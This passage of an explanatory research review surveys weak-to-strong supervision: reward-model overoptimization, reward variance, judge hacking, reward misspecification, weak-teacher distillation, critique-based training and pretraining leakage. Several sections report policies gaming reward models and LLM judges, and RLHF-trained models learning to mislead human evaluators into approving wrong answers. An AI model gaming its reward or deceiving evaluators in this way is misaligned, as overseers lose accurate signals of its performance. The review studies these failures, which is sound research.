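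Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall when the judge is a language model that does not reason before judging. But policies trained with judges that did reason first scored very highly with a separate gold-standard judge. Giving the non-reasoning judges grading criteria written by the gold-standard judge did not produce the same improvement. Better judges can therefore prevent the decline, at least over the training in that study. But the gold-standard judge is also a model, and a policy might learn to get high scores from it without improving.

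Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of training data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and a 4-billion-parameter policy generated the responses. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy.

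This peak rose extremely slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula fit well, with an R² of at least 0.97 for clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 when a third of the labels were flipped. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model:

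gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, *K* the allowed KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, and *p* the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. If *p* is 1, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. The proof assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside the data. Real reward models generalize to new responses, so the experiments are better evidence for the formula than the proof is. However, the experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

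### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Research on reward models usually measures accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, as the weak-to-strong experiments on reward modeling did. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that how much a policy learns also depends on whether the reward model gives clearly different scores to the responses the policy currently writes. Reward variance, the variance of the scores across those responses, measures this.

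In an invented example, a policy is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer to each question. Reward model A always scores the right answer 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49, and gives scores outside this range only to responses that the policy almost never writes. Reward model B scores the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 on three quarters of the questions, and reverses these scores on the rest.

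| | Pairs ranked correctly | Average lead of the right answer | Eventual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 100% | 0.02 | 100% |
| Reward model B | 75% | 0.40 | 75% |

Which reward model is better depends on how long training lasts. The policy initially improves at a rate proportional to the average reward lead of right answers over wrong ones, so it improves 20 times faster with B. With enough training, though, it would answer every question correctly under A but get a quarter of them wrong under B.

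Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance to an eighth of its value therefore doubles this minimum time, however accurate the reward model is.

The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model called ArmoRM as the ground truth. The other reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences between the policy's responses, between responses from an existing dataset, or both. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores to make a reward model with perfect rankings but little variance in its scores.

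| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models raised the ground truth reward faster than ArmoRM did. Over longer training, policies trained with imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

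After one pass, the gain in ground truth reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation comes from only a handful of reward models, including one designed to be perfectly accurate but to train the policy slowly, so it does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

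The reward model trained on the dataset's responses ranked 76.2% of the dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it was used to train. Reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A weakly supervised reward model could therefore have a high PGR on fixed comparisons and still train a policy badly.

The best reward model also differed between policies, which suggests that a weak reward model can train a strong policy poorly even if the policy doesn't exploit any mistake. A reward model that can tell bad responses from decent ones, but not decent ones from excellent ones, will give nearly all of a strong policy's responses similar scores, so the policy will learn little.

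### When people are the evaluators

Responses that a reward model overrates might not fool the people whose judgment it was trained to predict. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having 45 paid evaluators judge responses that a model wrote before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. One version of the model was trained with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, and another with one based on human judgments of this kind of argument. In the programming task, a different seven-billion-parameter model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Programming students then had ten minutes to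 judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

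Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed.

The reading results are weaker evidence than they appear. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that the reward models never saw the passage and that the policy saw only a short part of it, which was not enough to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The policy could therefore learn to sound convincing even though it could seldom learn to answer correctly.

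The critics repeated the training with general preferences, gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed most of the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although the training setup had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

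Wen, Zhong and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information, since real evaluators often lack time to check a long text. That is a reasonable model of weak supervision, but it does not explain why the policy, which is supposed to know more than its supervisor, also lacked the text. The original reading result shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has enough information to find the right answer. The repeat shows that ordinary preference rewards can raise accuracy when both have enough.

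### Is the problem the gap or the reward model?

A small reward model supervising a large policy is less accurate than a larger reward model would be, and it is also less capable than the policy. Switching to an even smaller reward model both lowers accuracy and widens the capability gap with the policy, so testing whether the gap itself causes harm requires keeping the reward model fixed and varying the policy. The experiments by Aouad and colleagues, and those by Razin and colleagues in the table above, kept the policy fixed and varied the reward model or its data. They show that reward quality matters, but they don't show whether a stronger policy exploits the same reward more.

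Gao and colleagues tested how policy size affects overoptimization, but only with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. This held whether the proxy had 12 million parameters, 500 times fewer than the larger policy, or 3 billion. They had expected a larger policy to overoptimize faster. They warn that the trend may not hold once policies are capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model.

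Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable agents often earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulations, covering traffic, a pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As capability increased, true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the agent's behavior changed abruptly at a certain size.

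In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast but left its passengers stuck. In the Atari game, larger agents usually did better on the true reward as well as the one they were trained on. The traffic reward was written by hand and wrong in a fixed way, unlike the scores of a weaker model trained on correct examples.

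Greater capability can also reduce this kind of failure. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all of them did well on the visible tests, but stronger models' performance dropped less on the hidden tests, apparently because they better understood what the program was for. Even the strongest models' performance dropped somewhat. The comparison does not involve training a policy on the tests, so it qualifies the 2022 result without contradicting it.

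The most systematic recent test, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using scores from a range of judges that read each solution without the correct answer. In the table, AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, measured before training. Exploitation is the rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, as a share of the largest possible rise. All models in the table are from the Qwen2.5 family.

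| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Exploitation | Accuracy before and after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.97 | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 61% → 61% |

Better judges were harder to exploit. The larger policy did not consistently exploit the same judge more than the smaller policy did, and it exploited the 3B judge less. The size of the gap between judge and policy was not decisive either, since the 0.5B policy exploited the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy exploited the 7B judge, even though the 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy.

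None of the 12 judge-policy pairings Wang tested raised average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. Training on correct answers instead of a judge's feedback raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so the short training probably explains some of the lack of progress. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap between judge and policy from that of the judge's accuracy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many of the problems as the policy could. The study is therefore weak evidence about supervising a policy more capable than the judge, though it is good evidence that judge quality matters.

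This evidence supports the claim that weak reward models guide strong policies poorly, but mainly because weak reward models are inaccurate. Most of the evidence that a stronger policy makes the problem worse comes from hand-written rewards. Comparisons using learned reward models and language-model judges do not show the same effect, but they cover only small differences between policies, and none of those policies was close to the capability of current frontier models.

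Weak guidance can also still produce an improvement. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and reached a peak of 72.6%, while a policy trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. If the judge's own accuracy counts as the supervisor's score, this gives a PGR of about 56%. (The 45% that Kenton and colleagues call "performance gap recovered" is a different measure, which compares training with an added critic to this ordinary training.)

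That 56% applies only at the policy's peak accuracy. As training continued, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling the policy's correct solutions from its wrong ones. The researchers could find the peak because they had the correct answers. Developers with only the weak judge would see the reward still rising and have no obvious reason to stop training.

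## When do weak models succeed in training stronger policies?

A weak model that scores a policy's responses has to judge work it may be unable to do itself. It can also help by writing solutions for the policy to imitate or by criticizing the policy's answers. Several studies have found that policies improve from such help, sometimes far beyond the weak model's own level, so the failures of weak reward models do not mean weak guidance always fails.

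In most of these studies, though, the weak model had learned from correct answers, or the researchers used correct answers to filter its outputs. Either makes supervision easier than it would be without access to correct answers.

### Imitating a weaker model's reasoning

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, small Qwen2.5 models served as the weak teachers. They wrote a step-by-step solution to each problem in the harder part of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The researchers then finetuned students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to reproduce these solutions. This training used no rewards, so the students had no reward model to exploit.

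The study reports that this recovered up to 94.34% of the gains from reinforcement learning. The figure is the "reasoning gap recovered", the variant of PGR whose ceiling is the same student after reinforcement learning, here on correct answers. It comes from a 7B student and a 1.5B teacher on 500 MATH test problems:

(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 94%

The table gives the 7B student's accuracy on this test, in percent, under different kinds of training.

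| Teacher | Teacher's score | Solutions used | Student's score | Reasoning gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before training | – | – | 60.2 | – |
| 0.5B | 32.2 | All | 52.0 | 41% |
| 0.5B | 32.2 | Correct only | 69.2 | 77% |
| 1.5B | 59.0 | All | 71.2 | 58% |
| 1.5B | 59.0 | Correct only | 79.0 | 94% |
| None, reinforcement learning | – | – | 80.2 | 100% |

The 94% recovery depends on a filter that discarded every solution with a wrong final answer. Without the filter, the same teacher and student recovered 58%. Training on all of the smallest teacher's solutions made the student worse, but the formula still gives 41% because, like PGR, it does not account for such a decline.

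Larger students did not learn more from the 1.5B teacher. The 14B and 32B students both reached 70.2% when trained on all of its solutions, 10 to 12 points below their scores after reinforcement learning. With a better teacher, a 7B model, the 32B student scored 81.6%, close to the 82.2% it reached through reinforcement learning.

Teachers that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning were the most useful. The 7B student reached 71.2% with a 1.5B teacher that had this training, but only 67.2% with a 32B teacher that did not. On a 40-question competition test, the 32B teacher scored 42.5% and the 1.5B teacher 27.5%, yet the 32B teacher's student scored 40.0% and the 1.5B teacher's student 52.5%. Among teachers without this training, larger ones did not produce meaningfully better students.

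Even solutions with wrong final answers were useful. A 7B student trained only on these scored 70.2% on MATH, ten points above its starting score and one point below its score after training on all the solutions. A solution can contain many correct steps before an arithmetic slip, so the student can still learn from it how to work through a long problem.

This looks like elicitation, since the student can hardly have learned the right answers from wrong ones. Part of the gain may just come from better formatting. Before training, the 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, where guessing would get about 25%. It probably often failed to give an answer in the expected form, and training on almost any set of well-formatted solutions could correct that.

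Another group had trained the teachers with reinforcement learning on MATH, rewarding correct final answers. The study therefore shows that a small model can quickly pass on what it learned from correct answers. Training the 7B student on the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions took about a 25th of the time that reinforcement learning did. The study is weaker evidence about problems whose answers nobody knows, because the teacher could not have learned to reason this way from them.

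### Rewards that are often wrong

Reinforcement learning can tolerate very poor supervision, at least for some policies. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems (puzzles that require working through an algorithm). In such training, a program normally compares the policy's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers weakened this supervision by cutting the training set to as few as eight problems, replacing correct answers with wrong ones, or rewarding the policy for agreeing with itself. No weaker model supplied the rewards, so the study is about poor rewards in general.

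When trained on eight problems, the policies differed greatly in how long their training reward kept rising. Rahman and colleagues count the reward as saturated once it reaches 99% of its maximum. The table shows how many steps each policy took to saturate in mathematics, and how many points it had gained by then on two sets of test problems.

| Policy | Steps to saturation | Gain in mathematics | Gain in science |
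|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model mastered its eight training problems fastest and improved least on other problems, which suggests that it memorized the answers. Slow saturation is a good but imprecise sign that a model will improve on other problems. The general Qwen model saturated well before the math-specialized one but gained slightly more in mathematics. On graph problems, a Llama model saturated after 29 steps but gained more on one of the two tests than a Qwen model that took 150 steps.

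To make the rewards noisy, the researchers replaced the correct answers to some problems with the wrong answer that the policy gave most often. This kind of noise is demanding because it rewards a mistake that the policy already tends to make. The training algorithm learns from differences in reward between responses to the same problem, so the policy would learn nothing from a wrong answer that it never gave.

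Most policies did nearly as well with 30% of the training answers wrong as with none wrong. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with 70% wrong. Their results on graph problems got worse once half the answers were wrong, and so did Llama's results in mathematics and science. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same whatever share of the answers was wrong, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

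The Qwen result may be due more to Qwen than to the rewards. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier findings that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones, so a policy can improve under noisy rewards without learning much from the correct ones among them.

Self-generated rewards were less reliable. One kind rewarded the policy for confidence, and performance collapsed in every setting. The other, majority voting, rewarded answers that matched the policy's most common answer to the same problem. It produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics and science. A general 3B Qwen model improved in science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which guaranteed that its answers would all agree.

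The researchers looked for a property that would predict these failures before training. In mathematics, Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, so variety did not predict the failures. But Llama's reasoning was less faithful, meaning that its written steps less often supported its final answer, as judged by another language model. In science, most of the correct responses from every policy were faithful, and only the variety of their faithful responses set the better policies apart. The share of faithful responses therefore does not predict success on its own in every subject.

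Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair Llama 3.2 3B before reinforcement learning. They finetuned one version on written-out reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems and another on only the final solutions to the same problems. They also repeated both kinds of finetuning after continuing the model's pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Finetuning on reasoning made the policy's responses more faithful and delayed saturation. It led to modest gains with eight training problems and with majority voting, but when 70% of the answers were wrong, it helped only after the extra pretraining. Combining the extra pretraining with finetuning on reasoning gave the best results in all three settings. Finetuning on solutions alone mostly failed, even after the extra pretraining. This is good evidence that learning to reason first makes a policy more robust to poor rewards, but weaker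 evidence that faithfulness is the cause, because the finetuning changed much else about the model.

The researchers used correct answers even where the rewards did not use them. Before training, they checked 16 of the policy's attempts at each problem against the correct answer and kept only the problems it solved at least once but not every time. The reasoning that repaired Llama also came only from solutions with correct final answers.

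### Passing on what reinforcement learning changed

A small model that has gone through reinforcement learning has useful new habits, but it still has the limits of its size. A larger student that copies it takes on both. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, transfer only the change, by comparing the small model before and after its training. For each token that the student might write next, the reward is

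*r* = log *P*(after) − log *P*(before)

The small model computes both probabilities from what the student has written so far. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 gets about -0.69. The student generates its own responses and trains to increase this reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from its original behavior.

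The formula works because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, at its optimum, multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here β is the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability therefore equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the reward recovered this way is approximate.

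Suppose a problem has a good approach and a bad one, and reinforcement learning raised the small model's chance of taking the good one from 20% to 40%, which multiplied its odds by about 2.7. A stronger student already takes the good approach 50% of the time. Copying the small model would lower this to 40%. Applying the small model's change to the student instead, with a penalty weight of 1, would multiply the student's odds by the same 2.7 and raise its chance to about 73%.

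In the main experiment, reinforcement learning had raised a 1.5B model's accuracy from 28.5% to 51.3% on the 2024 AIME and from 24.0% to 37.5% on the 2025 AIME. The table shows three students' accuracy (%) before and after they trained on the change in that model.

| Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
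| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The last two students improved even though they started out better than the small model. When R1-Distill-7B copied the small model directly, its score on the 2024 test fell from 56.7% to about 50%. The same weak model could help or harm the student, depending on what the student learned from it.

The transfer also takes little compute. It took about four hours on eight A100 processors, while 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-7B took about 320 hours on 32 of them. Training a 1.5B model for the same number of steps took half as long. When the small model was trained for at least 600 steps before the transfer, the 7B model did better on the 2025 test than after direct reinforcement learning for a similar time.

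As with a learned reward model, a higher reward did not always mean higher accuracy. Practice responses of up to 6,000 tokens moved Qwen3-1.7B further in the direction of the small model's change than responses of up to 2,000 tokens did, but average accuracy was lower, at 45.6% compared with 48.8%. Feng and colleagues think the reward becomes unreliable when the student writes text that neither version of the small model would be likely to write. The best strength for the KL penalty varied between pairs of models, so the method adjusts it during training.

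The student's training uses no correct answers, but the small model's reinforcement learning did, with a program checking its answers to set the reward. The log-ratio transfers the result of that checking to the student, so the method reuses verified feedback. It would help with superhuman oversight only if someone could provide such feedback on related, easier tasks.

Two earlier methods used similar log-ratios on human-style preferences. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B chat model on UltraFeedback, then trained a 7B model to reproduce the change this made in the small model. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, the small model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 4.0% and the large model's rose from 39.7% to 49.6%. When the large model was trained directly on the same preferences, its win rate was 39.3%. They cannot explain why the effect was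 larger in the 7B model. The preferences came from GPT-4's ratings, so the weak model had learned from a much stronger one.

In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the weak model a smaller role. Preference labels still showed which response was better, and the weak model only chose which 30% of the tokens in each response the policy trained on. When a model with 410 million parameters chose the tokens, a policy 16.8 times its size slightly outperformed one trained on every token. But a 13B policy ended up worse than before training when the model choosing its tokens had trained on less than about 70% of the preference data, while about 40% was enough for a 1.1B policy.

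### Criticism from a weaker model

A critic that cannot solve a problem may still be able to point out that an answer overlooks a condition. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested this without any training. A strong model answered a question, a weak model criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. The table gives the strong model's accuracy in percent.

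| Test | Strong model | Critic | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | Phi-4 14B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions | Phi-4 14B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

Only the IFEval gain is large. The AIME gain is two more problems out of 60, and the GPQA gain is about three more questions out of 198.

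The researchers did not test revision without a critique, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. In another comparison, they gave the strong model four attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any of them was right. On IFEval, the model solved 72.3% of questions without revision and 84.6% when it revised each answer using the critique of that answer. When it used one randomly chosen critique for all four answers, it still solved 83.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on a critique of the specific answer.

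On GPQA, the content of the critique mattered more. In four attempts, the model solved 74.8% of questions without revision, 77.3% when it revised each answer using the critique written for that answer, and 72.2% when it used a random critique. The score fell to 68.2% with critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to benefit from critiques without seeing them:

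1. The strong model answers each question several times, the weak model criticizes the answers, and the strong model revises them.
2. A filter keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct.
3. The strong model, without the critique, trains to give each token of its original answer the probability it would give that token after reading the critique.
4. The process repeats with new answers from the updated model.

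On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The science experiment used a different pair of models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 121 held-out GPQA questions as the test set. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth, and identifying the sixth pass as the best required the correct answers.

The science critic had only been pretrained, so it had less help from correct answers than the weak models in the demonstration and log-ratio studies. (The IFEval critic had been finetuned on 2,500 example responses.) But the filter checked every revised answer against the correct one. Developers with those answers could use them to reward the strong model directly, and Jin and colleagues do not report how their method compares with that. Without the answers, developers would need another way to remove misleading critiques, which on GPQA left the strong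 model worse off than no critique.

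## Does success depend on what the strong model already knows?

In many of the successes so far, weak labels may have elicited what the strong model already knew. If so, weak supervision should work best on tasks the model represents clearly before training on those labels, and the results would be a poorer guide to tasks that no one has ever demonstrated to the model.

### What a five-example prompt can do

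Burns and colleagues tested how well their models could do seven of the 22 classification datasets from a prompt alone. Three of the seven cover moral judgment, and the others cover science, reading comprehension and social situations. For the science questions, the model received a question and an answer and had to output 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. Each prompt had one version with no examples and another with five correctly labeled examples.

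Most of the models did poorly with either version, but accuracy rose steeply among the largest. On many of the tasks, the largest models given five examples rivaled the same models finetuned on correct labels. Five examples can hardly teach a model science or ethics, so these models must have already known most of what they needed.

The median PGR of nearly 80% came from a student of that size, so weak supervision may have seemed most effective on the tasks where the student needed the least supervision.

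Still, accuracy was lower when the researchers labeled the five examples with a weak supervisor's predictions instead of correct labels, and it improved with better supervisors. For the largest students, prompting with these weakly labeled examples matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels, but finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

### Reading a concept from the activations

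A linear probe tests more directly whether a model represents a concept. Researchers freeze the model, record its activations *h* for each input, and train only the weights *w* and the constant *b* in

P(correct) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where σ is the sigmoid function from reward modeling. The probe can only add up activations with different weights, so if it does well, the model already holds the answer in a form that is easy to read. If it does badly, the information may be missing or may just be stored in a more complicated form.

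Burns and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the model's final layer, and averaged the results over some of their language datasets.

| What the researchers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe on the pretrained model, with correct labels | 72% |
| The whole model on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| The whole model on correct labels | 82% |

The pretrained model did not represent most of these tasks in a fully linear form, since the first probe scored ten points below full finetuning. Finetuning on weak labels raised the probe's accuracy by six points, even though some of the labels were wrong. The second probe's 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly supervised model's own answers, so the model's activations contained better information about the right answer than its output showed. Weak labels may have made the true concept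 easier to find in the activations, while the model also learned to repeat some of the supervisor's mistakes in its output.

The second probe needed correct labels, so it is useful only for diagnosis. It also can't show whether the weak labels brought out a concept or taught it, since most of them were right. Repeating the test with a student that had little pretraining would help tell these apart.

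Burns and colleagues also ran weak-to-strong experiments in which they froze both models and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. The pattern of results was similar to that of full finetuning. The frozen strong models could not develop new internal features, so the gains had to come from features they already had.

### Pretraining leakage

The strong models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, including people's answers to questions much like those in the tests. Burns and colleagues call this exposure to human-level performance of a task "pretraining leakage". They consider it highly likely that the pretraining data contained, in some form, simple science questions similar to those in SciQ.

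Leakage could inflate the results because weak labels then only need to elicit skills that people have already demonstrated. A superhuman model might have skills that no text demonstrates, such as ones it learned through reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues expect such skills to be harder to elicit. They also suspect, but did not test, that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, which would make the five-example results especially optimistic.

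*Task Contamination* (2023) partly supports that suspicion. It looked for training examples from 16 classification tasks and one other task in the pretraining data of language models, including GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On classification tasks that could not have leaked, prompted models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. For one task, the number of examples the researchers could extract from a model had a correlation of 0.88 with its accuracy. More capable models may remember more and solve more, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that leakage raised the scores. The models were also much weaker than today's.

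### Students that had never seen a label

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid leakage by switching to images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, and their students used two networks trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The DINO networks had never seen an example of the classification task or any other task, and they could not be prompted.

AlexNet labeled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The researchers trained a linear probe on each DINO network with these labels and tested it on another 10,000 photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

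| DINO network | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5% |

For the stronger network, the calculation is

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%

Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that a model acquired without demonstrations. The better student gained more points but had a lower PGR.

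The test has several limits. DINO was pretrained without labels, but it learned from ImageNet's own photographs, which people had collected by category, so human judgment still shaped its pretraining. People also recognize objects well, and the task depends on visible features that a network can learn from pictures alone. The ability to make other judgments, such as whether a program is safe, may not emerge in the same way. Because the students were linear probes, the experiment could succeed only if the categories were already easy to read from the activations.

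There is little other evidence from settings without leakage. The most direct test would be to remove a task's traces from a language model's pretraining data and then repeat the three training runs, but no one appears to have done this. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess models don't provide this evidence, since their initial failures were largely due to format.

### Knowledge that weak labels did not bring out

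*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* repeated the experiment with AlexNet and the ResNet-50 version of DINO, then had AlexNet label distorted photographs. The students were trained and tested on photographs with the same distortion. These are five of the 20 conditions, with accuracy in percent.

| Photographs | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 56.3 | 64.0 | 74% |
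| Changed brightness | 42.7 | 58.6 | 40% |
| JPEG compression | 37.7 | 53.0 | 10% |
| Changed contrast | 9.2 | 52.0 | 3% |
| Glass blur | 10.7 | 30.9 | −9% |

The 74% in the first row is higher than the original 57.8% for the same two models, but the accuracy gap between those models is under eight points, so a difference of little more than one point in the student's accuracy accounts for the increase.

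A strong model can have useful knowledge, receive labels far better than chance, and still gain little from them. When the photographs were distorted by changing their contrast, correct labels brought the strong model to 52% accuracy, which shows that it still had useful knowledge about them, but weak labels left it near 10%. The weak labels were still better than guessing among the 1,000 categories, which would be right 0.1% of the time. With JPEG compression, AlexNet labeled more than a third of the photographs correctly, yet the strong model gained only about 1.5 of a possible 15 points.

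Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that success also depends on how the two models' knowledge fits together. They describe what each model knows by the main directions in which its activations vary. In their account, the student falls short of its ceiling to the extent that correct labels would have taught it things the supervisor cannot represent.

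In one of their examples, the strong model's main feature is the correct answer itself. The weak model's main feature is a mixture, with 60% of its variance from the correct answer and 40% from something unrelated. The weak model has a mean squared error of 0.4, while the strong model trained on its labels has an error of 0.16. The unrelated part matches none of the strong model's main features, so it doesn't affect the strong model's predictions on new data. The remaining error arises because the weak labels understate the true signal, and the strong model learns to understate it too.

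Xue and colleagues turned this into a measure that needs no labels for the task. It estimates how much of the strong model's main features the weak model's features do not cover. They tried it with 150 supervisors on predicting the properties of molecules, 22 on moral judgment, and 28 on science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension. The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three experiments. Among the smaller language models, it predicted the error much better than the supervisor's size did.

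The molecule experiment is also largely free of leakage from human writing. The researchers pretrained their models on a collection of molecules, then finetuned them to predict properties such as solubility in water. But they report the student's error, not its gain over the supervisor, so the experiment is better evidence for their measure than for the claim that weak supervision works without leakage. They also used the same strong model throughout each experiment, so their results can't show whether a student that knows more recovers more of the gap.

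### Pretraining as a head start

Two theoretical papers from May 2026 try to explain how prior knowledge helps. Yao and colleagues, who tested hundreds of versions of Pythia and OLMo on preference data, also built a mathematical model of pretraining. In their setup, each input is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the correct answer depends only on the point's position along one direction. The inputs vary most along a second direction, which a model can find without labels. They assume that pretraining finds this second direction and that it lies close to the first. The supervisor's direction is only partly right.

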